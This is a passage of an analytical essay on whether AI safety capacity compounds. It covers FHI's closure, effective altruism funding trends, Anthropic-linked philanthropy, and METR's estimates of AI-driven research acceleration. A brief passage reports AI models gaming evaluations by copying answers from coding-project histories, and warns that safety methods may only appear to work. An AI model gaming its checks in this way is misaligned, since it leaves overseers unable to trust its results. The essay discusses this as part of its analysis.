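FHI's funding then grew faster than its ability to use it. Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018, but the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of the grant remained unspent, many of the researchers left, and by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

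FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university had complaints too, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepts that FHI invested too little in those relations.

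In 2023, the university suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and since apologised for. It concluded that he didn't hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

### Subtracting the chance of closure

The possibility of closure lowers the growth that a founder or funder should expect. Suppose an institution's capacity grows at rate g, and each year it faces a constant hazard c of closing and losing everything. After t years, its capacity has multiplied by e^(gt) if it is still open, and the chance that it is still open is e^(−ct). Its average size, counting closure as zero, is the product of the two:

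N(0)e^(gt) × e^(−ct) = N(0)e^((g − c)t)

The hazard of closure is therefore subtracted from the growth rate. The table starts with an institution that grows by 20% a year while it is open.

| Yearly chance of closure | Average growth a year | Average size after ten years | Chance of still being open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 6.2 times | 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 3.7 times | 60% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2 times | 35% |
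| 20% | −4% | 0.7 times | 11% |

In every row, an institution that survives is 6.2 times its original size, so someone who looks only at survivors would see 20% growth whatever the risk.

The risk that an institution closes adds to the risk that AI arrives before its capacity is of use. Under the earlier rule, building capacity was worthwhile if its growth rate g was greater than the deadline's hazard h. With a closure hazard c, g has to be greater than h + c. If c is 5%, the growth an institution needs rises from 4.6% to 10% a year on Ord's timelines, and from 19% to about 25% on Daniel Kokotajlo's.

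One institution's history is weak evidence about the size of c. A single closure after 19 years suggests a yearly chance of about 5%, but that outcome would not be very surprising if the chance were as low as 0.1% or as high as 18%. The risk also changes over time. FHI's was probably highest when its first grant was running out and again after the faculty stopped it from hiring.

Lightcone's risk is easier to see because it publishes the amount it needs. It expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, only about $57,000 above that threshold, though some donations may have come by other routes. Its position had worsened after a large funder withdrew. The grants in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) included a final $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong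 and new projects. If Lightcone's value grows by 10% a year, a yearly chance of closure of about 9% would cancel that growth.

### What survives a closure

FHI's papers and books remain after its closure, and so do many of the people it trained, but the formula counts closure as a total loss. If a share f of an institution's capacity carries on elsewhere, the amount to subtract is c(1 − f). With a 10% yearly chance of closure and 70% of capacity surviving, growth of 20% falls to about 16%, instead of 8% under the original formula.

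Nobody has measured f for FHI, but it was probably high. FHI's AI governance team became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, became the founding director of a similar centre at Cambridge. Jan Leike, who did technical research at FHI, later helped create the method of training chatbots on human feedback and led alignment research at OpenAI.

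FHI can't take credit for all of this, since people this able might well have found other routes into the field. Sandberg says that for many of FHI's topics, associates elsewhere did most of the field-building.

FHI's closure did end an unusual arrangement in which philosophers, computer scientists and biologists could work on whatever they thought mattered most. The university's rules had also made it too difficult for Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, to accept a grant to extend a Covid forecasting project to the whole world. By the time it closed, FHI had been unable to grow for more than three years, a loss that the formula leaves out because it counts only the final closure.

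Founders can reduce these losses. A team that becomes independent early, as the governance team did, no longer depends on its parent's survival. Looking after the parent institution may also be worth the time. If FHI had faced a 10% yearly chance of closure and could have halved it by accepting growth of 18% instead of 20%, its average growth, allowing for the risk of closure, would have risen from 8% to 12%.

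The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty as FHI, lasted longer. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. FHI might have lasted longer if it had kept writing the kind of papers its early funders wanted, but then it might never have turned to AI. Sandberg finds some consolation in FHI not outliving its purpose, because an institution that outlives its purpose keeps using money and people that could do more good elsewhere.

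## Forecasting growth from a trend: philanthropic money since 2015

Money can grow much faster than an institution, and it can also disappear faster. Donors to effective altruism funded much of AI safety. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in its article *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism as of July 2021, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He calculated that the total had grown by 37% a year.

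At that rate, the total would have passed $220 billion in July 2026 and reached about $250 billion by December. Todd didn't forecast these totals. He thought one more very large donor was likely, but expected growth to become harder after that. Going from $60 billion to $120 billion might take someone as rich as Jeff Bezos, or about ten ordinary billionaires.

The 37% depends on just two rough estimates, one for 2015 and one for 2021. Todd warned that the second could easily be off by $10 billion. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk later that year, he said his figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the true total for 2021 was a fifth of his estimate, the money hadn't grown since 2015.

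Todd spread the growth over five years, although the period from 2015 to July 2021 is closer to six. Over six years, the growth rate is 29% a year, which gives a forecast of about $180 billion by December 2026 instead of $250 billion.

Two fortunes made up 85% of the total. One belonged to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with his wife, Cari Tuna. The other belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that didn't exist in 2015. FTX accounted for almost half of the increase, and without it the growth rate falls from 37% to about 24%.

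The money effective altruism already had didn't cause either fortune to grow. Facebook's share price would have risen without the movement, and a larger fund doesn't reliably attract another billionaire. The total had risen quickly, but no compounding process was there to keep it rising.

### The collapse of FTX

In mid-2022, Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, and *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* puts the movement's peak funding at close to $50 billion. Todd had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. FTX collapsed completely in November 2022.

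Moskovitz's wealth had also fallen, from $25 billion in Todd's estimate to about $14 billion, including money already in foundations. If everything else in Todd's estimate stayed the same, about $20 billion remained, which is growth of 10% a year since 2015. At Todd's 37% growth rate, the total would have been about $70 billion by then.

The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of work on long-term risks. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, said it would raise its standards for new grants, though it still expected to spend billions over the coming decades. Organisations that had never received FTX money could therefore find it harder to get funding.

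Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some non-profits had counted on FTX grants that never arrived, and that the bankruptcy process clawed back others. Spending the money sooner would not have avoided the problem. A court later sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Other funders' support for building the movement, excluding FTX, also rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Anyone who hired staff because of the 77% rise would have seen most of that increase disappear within a year.

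### Money from Anthropic

The next large fortune came from the AI company Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that each had about $3.7 billion, and the pledge's value has risen rapidly since.

| 2026 | Value of Anthropic used in the estimate | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | $183 billion | About $21 billion |
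| March | $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |

The November figures come from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), published just after the company went public. The pledge had grown more than fivefold in ten months. Another two years of growth at that rate would make it worth more than $6 trillion, so the trend is unsuitable for forecasting.

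Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), stockholders still have to approve this, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The company's main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers displaced by AI, which means much of the money may never reach AI safety.

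Far less money has reached organisations so far. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these figures include some double counting.

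| Stage | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | A fall in the share price, or founders who change their minds |
| Planned for Anthropic's fund | About $75 billion | A stockholder vote, or a fall in the share price |
| AI safety grants expected in 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Optimistic estimates and double counting |

Even the last row is partly extrapolated. The bulletin's figure of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Most of the wealth is also still in shares, and Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027.

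Whether the money has kept up with Todd's trend depends on whose money is included. The founders' pledge and Moskovitz's fortune come to about half of the $250 billion the trend implied. Adding Anthropic's fund brings the total to about four fifths. In July, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the combined assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, well above the trend. But the OpenAI Foundation isn't committed to effective altruism, and Anthropic's best-known founders have distanced themselves from the movement.

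Even a perfect match between the forecast and the outcome would have been mostly luck, because the sources of the money changed. One of the two fortunes behind the trend vanished, the other shrank, and a larger fortune came from a company that was only a few months old when Todd published his estimate.

### Two curves through the same points

A longer record would help, but less than it might seem. Growth that will soon level off can look exponential for years. In the standard S-shaped model, called logistic growth, a quantity N with a ceiling K grows at the rate

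r(1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate when N is tiny. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still 95% as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and at half the ceiling it is half as fast. Early data therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

The table shows an invented series that rises from 10 to 46 over five years, much like Todd's figures in billions. One column gives an exponential curve fitted to the series, and the other two give fitted S-curves with ceilings of 200 and 100.

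| Year | Data | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 200 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 26 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 34 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 46 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 44.4 |
| 7 | | 85 | 74 | 64 |
| 10 | | 212 | 125 | 86 |
| 15 | | 974 | 181 | 98 |

Up to year five, all three curves stay within 1.6 of the data. Todd thought his own total could be wrong by 10, so no one could tell the curves apart using measurements like his. By year ten, the exponential is about two and a half times as high as the lower S-curve, and by year fifteen it is ten times as high.

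The exponential fits slightly better, but that is weak evidence against a ceiling. Under the S-curve with a ceiling of 200, yearly growth slows from about 38% to 32% between the first year and the last, which is hard to detect in six noisy figures.

Any estimate of the ceiling has to use other information. Todd guessed that signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, had pledged about $600 billion. If a fifth of them supported effective altruism, that would be $120 billion. His 37% trend would have passed $120 billion in 2024 and $600 billion in 2029, so it could have continued only with much richer donors or support from an implausible share of the existing ones.

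An S-curve, however, isn't necessarily a safer forecast. Someone who assumed in 2021 that the total would level off at $100 billion would have missed both the collapse of FTX and the rise of Anthropic. Neither curve suits money that comes from a few volatile fortunes. A list of possible events, such as a crash in one company's shares or a new donor, would have been more useful to an organisation planning its budget.

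### Underestimating growth and expecting too much of it

Most people make the opposite mistake when growth really is exponential. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people the first few values of a fast-growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate a later value. In one example, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Another five years of the same growth would take it to about 22,000.

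Often, two thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't improve their answers, and people who dealt with growing quantities in daily life did no better.

The bias also appears when people have money at stake. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Life-Cycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth. They classified about a third as fully biased, meaning they ignored interest on interest entirely. People with stronger bias tended to have lower savings, and a simple graph didn't reduce the bias. A fully biased person would expect $46 billion growing at 37% a year to reach about $138 billion by December 2026, rather than $250 billion.

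The wording of a question can help people judge exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked people to estimate the benefit of slowing an epidemic. Most people drastically underestimated the number of infections avoided. They did better when given doubling times instead of growth rates, and the median answer was right when they were asked how much time slowing the epidemic would gain. So "doubles every 2.2 years" should be easier to understand than "grows 37% a year".

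These experiments measure only one kind of error, because the correct answer always assumes that growth continues. A participant who expected the pollution index to stop well short of 22,000 may have had a sensible view of pollution but still scored badly. The results show that people are poor at extending an exponential curve, which is a different skill from judging whether the growth will continue.

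People who know about the bias may overcorrect for it. A straight line through Todd's two estimates would have given about $54 billion for November 2022. That is well below the exponential forecast of $70 billion, but still more than twice the money that was left.

Growth can also fail to appear even when people work hard to produce it. *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* finds that public interest in the movement rose quickly from 2013, peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about its 2015 level, although several organisations were spending money on growth. Todd thought measures of public interest mattered less than the number of committed people, which he estimated had grown by about 14% in 2020, with a reasonable chance that it hadn't grown at all.

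This disagreement is now about how much AI wealth donors will give away. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger says spending 10% of the assets a year is "not a crazy assumption". The political theorist Rob Reich replies that wealthy people have usually given about 1% to 1.5%.

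If donors gave away 10% of Berger's $400 billion each year, that would be $40 billion, while 1% to 1.5% would be $4 billion to $6 billion. If the companies also lost 80% of their value, as Todd had feared for FTX, giving 1% would produce $800 million a year. The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, and both cover all causes, not only AI safety.

Reich also suggests expecting more money, because donors who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save for later. The money may also be more useful than its volatility suggests, because shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. FTX's value had no such connection to the problem its founders wanted to solve.

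*What if the third wave is a puddle* compares the excitement about new philanthropic money to the talk of "megaprojects" before FTX collapsed. It argues that some new money will come, though less than many expect, and recommends plans that organisations can reverse, because hiring ahead of the money could end in layoffs. This seems right for commitments such as permanent staff and long leases, but some preparation is cheap or would be useful even without the new money. For example, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has been building a supply chain for the phones its recipients will need whether or not the money comes.

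### The meta trap

Effective altruists call work on expanding their movement "meta". In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Peter Wildeford (2015), then named Peter Hurford, warned about where the temptation to spend everything on multiplying money and people could lead. He accepts the argument that if a donation to an anti-malaria charity does a lot of good, a donation to a group that raises several times that amount for the charity should do even more.

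Wildeford worries about taking the argument too far. He quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who feared a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

More distant work is riskier because errors in estimating counterfactual impact multiply at each step, just as the benefits do. Suppose one charity claims to raise $5 for malaria nets with each dollar, and another claims to raise $5 for the first charity. A donor who believes both expects one dollar to buy $25 worth of nets. But if 90% of the money at each stage would have come anyway, the dollar adds only 25 cents' worth, and the donor would have done more good by buying nets directly.

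Todd replied in *Why we need more meta* that Wildeford's post made good arguments, but that people were wrong to cite it as a reason not to donate to meta charities. He said most people who ran such charities already knew the arguments, and that a risk of going too far didn't show that the movement had done so.

Todd is right about the logic. The trap concerns what happens if growth work never gives way to anything else, and a young movement could be far from that point. But an organisation that knows about the trap can still fall into it if its funders reward it for growth.

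Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, added further traps. He uses "meta" for promoting effective altruism in general, in the hope that people will later do good projects, and excludes research into which causes matter most. He also thinks some of the problems affect work closer to the final goal, such as Giving What We Can's fundraising for particular charities.

The money committed to effective altruism shows that funds can grow faster than results. In early 2020, Todd estimated that the movement was spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of what he thought donors had committed by 2021. Since 2015, its spending had grown by 21% a year and its funds by 37%. Some of the delay in spending was deliberate, as Open Philanthropy kept its grants at $200 million to $300 million a year from 2017 so that it could evaluate its work and train more staff before expanding.

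Those are good reasons to wait, and models of the best spending rate can justify saving too. But they justify only a temporary delay, and a funder can guard against putting off direct work indefinitely by deciding in advance what would end the delay. For example, Open Philanthropy could have named the number of trained grantmakers at which it would start spending more.

### When money stops being the bottleneck

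As money becomes plentiful, each extra dollar buys less because something else becomes scarce. Todd illustrated this with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that a fund can safely spend 2% of its money a year forever, and that effective altruist donors need to employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each. The last column applies the same method to the roughly $20 billion that remained after FTX collapsed.

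| | 2015 | 2021 | After FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Available to spend each year | $200 million | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| Cost of salaries | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Surplus | $125 million | $775 million | $175 million |

The surplus, which Todd called a funding overhang, is much less stable than the money. Between the last two columns, the money falls by 60% and the surplus by 77%. If each person cost $200,000 a year instead, the last column would show a shortage of $50 million. So a career plan that makes sense with a large surplus can be wrong a year later.

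GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, went through such a reversal in 2022, before FTX collapsed. It had more money than it could spend on projects that met its standards, and planned to carry over about $110 million. Within months, it expected to have too little to fund all the good projects it found.

Money is still useful even when there is a real surplus, though another dollar is worth less compared with another person who can use it well. According to *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022), by August 2022 Todd had written a post asking people to stop saying "funding overhang", and Owen Cotton-Barratt had replied with one explaining why the term didn't mean that money was unhelpful.

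Todd named three kinds of people who were especially scarce in 2021: researchers with ideas for large projects, leaders who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He said he would usually value one extra person who was a good fit for such a role above a donor giving $3 million a year, and often above one giving $10 million. These figures are personal guesses, but they show how scarce he thought such people had become relative to money.

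AI safety seems to have a similar problem now. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to the funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, about one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. Longview has one for every $27 million. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for about $250 million. If AI safety received $10 billion a year, it would need about 700 grant staff at Coefficient Giving's ratio.

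Larger grants need fewer grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the grant. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Approving grants this way gets money out faster but leaves less time to find mistakes, and a funder won't know for years how many mistakes it has made.

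Larger grants also shift the bottleneck from funding to the organisations that receive it. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had about ten staff in 2025. Redwood can spend some of that on computing power and higher salaries, but it will also have to find researchers and managers. The field gains capacity if the salaries attract people from AI companies, but it mostly pays more for the same work if they come from other safety organisations.

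Some organisations can't take all the money on offer. METR, which assesses AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives because it must stay independent of them. Transformer also quotes a commenter on the EA Forum who predicted that donors from the AI industry would favour charities aligned with their interests. Transformer suspects that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, will get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. The new wealth could therefore leave some of the most important work short of funds while other projects compete to spend it.

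Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the non-profit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that an expected surge in funding makes earlier donations more valuable. According to Coefficient Giving, money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan. An early donor can pay for a manager who will be able to put the later money to use. If the surge turns out to be small, the manager will still have done some useful work, but an organisation that hired thirty people in expectation of it may have to dismiss most of them.

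## AI systems that do safety research

A funder can pay for research by AI systems as well as by people. A company that has trained a capable model can run thousands of copies of it, and some of those copies can work on the next model, which will be better at research. This looks like the clearest case of compounding returns in AI safety. However, if AI systems soon produce huge amounts of research, much of what human researchers write now will be redundant.

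The most detailed evidence comes from research that makes AI more powerful, not from research that makes it safer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, staff from the non-profit METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models.

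METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true multiple could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

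METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

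The conclusion therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work and has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) rejected part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because that part relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

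The acceleration surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that AI could be close to fully automating its research by the end of 2027. Todd's figures for philanthropic money show that such a trend can quickly stop holding.

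### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so a doubling would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before.

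Research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR's research has found that people struggle to answer questions like this accurately.

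Tadepalli (2026) thinks this reasoning gives AI too much credit in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but experiments use compute too. Allowing for a matching increase in experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

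Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Quadrupling experiment compute without adding labour would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, and spending was already growing before the acceleration, so the figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from experiment compute, but they do make Tadepalli's explanation plausible.

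### When the growth sustains itself

AI could double the speed of research once without making progress compound. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then slow down as good ideas became harder to find. Research compounds only if each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

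In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, data and training methods. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research.

In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

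The general condition uses a quantity called r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (It is different from the reproduction number R, although 1 is the critical value for both.) One doubling of software multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. There is also twice as much AI labour to supply it. The time a doubling takes therefore changes each time by a factor of

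2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% more time. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 years | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
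| 2 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Even when r is 0.8 and growth is slowing, software improves a thousandfold in about two years. A safety organisation with a five-year plan would therefore have little reason to care whether r was 0.8 or above 1, but it would care very much if r was 0.5.

### Estimates of r and the limits of computing power

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in the number of researchers. For computer vision, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for kinds of progress these figures leave out.

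All of this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. If researchers found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments, adding AI researchers to a fixed number of chips would achieve much less. Some discoveries may also have been easy only because nobody had worked at that scale before.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. They also argue that small experiments can stand in for large ones, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Still, the objection leads Eth and Davidson to lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either speed up or fade.

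*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a later model that uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and gives a 60% chance that progress speeds up after full automation. That 60% depends heavily on the chosen range. The distribution is log-uniform, as in the brick calculation, and 58% of it lies above 1. If the range started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance would fall to 44%.

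Their model also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, which brings growth closer to a steady exponential. If this halves the exponent in the formula above, an r of 1.2 shortens each doubling by 6% instead of 11%.

Overall, they think there is a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have done or to make sure development is safe.

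METR's assessment doesn't estimate r, because Anthropic's computing power was growing and people were still directing the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That makes a one-off jump less likely, but a year of growth can't show where the limit is.

### Does safety research compound too?

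Capabilities research compounds because it produces AI systems that are better at research. Most safety research produces something else, such as a method for detecting deception, which may be very valuable but doesn't supply more researchers to work on the next method. The additional labour comes from capabilities research, so most safety research benefits from the exponential growth but doesn't drive it.

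Safety research can benefit greatly if somebody assigns AI labour to it. If safety received a fixed share of an AI company's computing power, its research labour would grow as fast as the rest of the company's. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee its actions.

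Equal shares of labour might not produce equal progress, because AI does better at tasks with checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. METR's figure of two comes from well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

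Much capabilities research comes with a score, such as how well a model predicts text or how many programming problems it solves. Some safety research does too, as when researchers hide a flaw in a model and count how often an AI auditor finds it. But nobody can score whether a method that keeps today's models honest will work on a much more capable one, because that model doesn't exist yet. The choice of which danger to work on is even harder to check.

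An AI system may also find ways to score well without solving the problem, as some models did when they copied answers from the histories of coding projects. In capabilities research, people usually discover this when the product disappoints its users. If a safety method only appears to work, people might not find out until the situation it was meant for arises.

If AI speeds up the checkable parts of safety research tenfold and the rest hardly at all, the field will produce far more results without understanding the problem much better. Counting papers would then be even more misleading than it was at the Future of Humanity Institute.

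Research on checking AI's work could compound, because better checks would let people trust AI systems with more safety research, including research on checking. This loop would sustain itself only if each improvement helped further research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it, meaning r is above 1. Nobody has an estimate of r for this kind of work.

### The dispute over new recruits

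If AI systems will soon do most research, training human researchers may be a poor investment. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who started serious AI safety work in the following year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and already favored putting less effort into the early stages of recruitment.

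Another commenter replied that very little of the good that people do in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake and building tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The commenter also thought that talented recruits would use AI to improve their own abilities, and that nobody needs five years of experience to contribute.

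The first commenter agreed about the five years and accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications. But people who can't contribute to research may still struggle, because potential mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. Someone with little knowledge of AI safety might get a job managing a group of AI agents, then be replaced by another agent. The second commenter suspected that this was mainly about jobs at AI companies, and thought it would be good if fewer recruits went there.

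Neither side had data on how quickly AI overtakes new researchers, but the cost of being overtaken is easy to estimate. If a quarter of the MATS fellows who stay in the field would not otherwise have entered it, each additional researcher costs about $204,000 to train, excluding later salary. Over a ten-year career, that is about $20,000 per year of research. If AI instead overtakes half of them before they contribute anything and the other half after two years, they contribute an average of one year each, and training costs about $204,000 per year of research.

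People can still do useful research even if AI systems are better at it. As long as computing power is scarce, companies will run AI systems on the most valuable problems and leave others for people. It makes sense to hire a recruit if their work is worth more than their salary and the time spent supervising them. The supervision is harder to justify than the salary, since an experienced mentor could spend the same hours directing AI agents.

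The first commenter's argument is therefore strongest against long training for junior research jobs. It is much weaker for someone who can be useful within months or whose work depends on other people's trust. Another commenter said capacity building was already shifting towards policy researchers, managers, operations staff and communicators.

### Work that AI will soon do better

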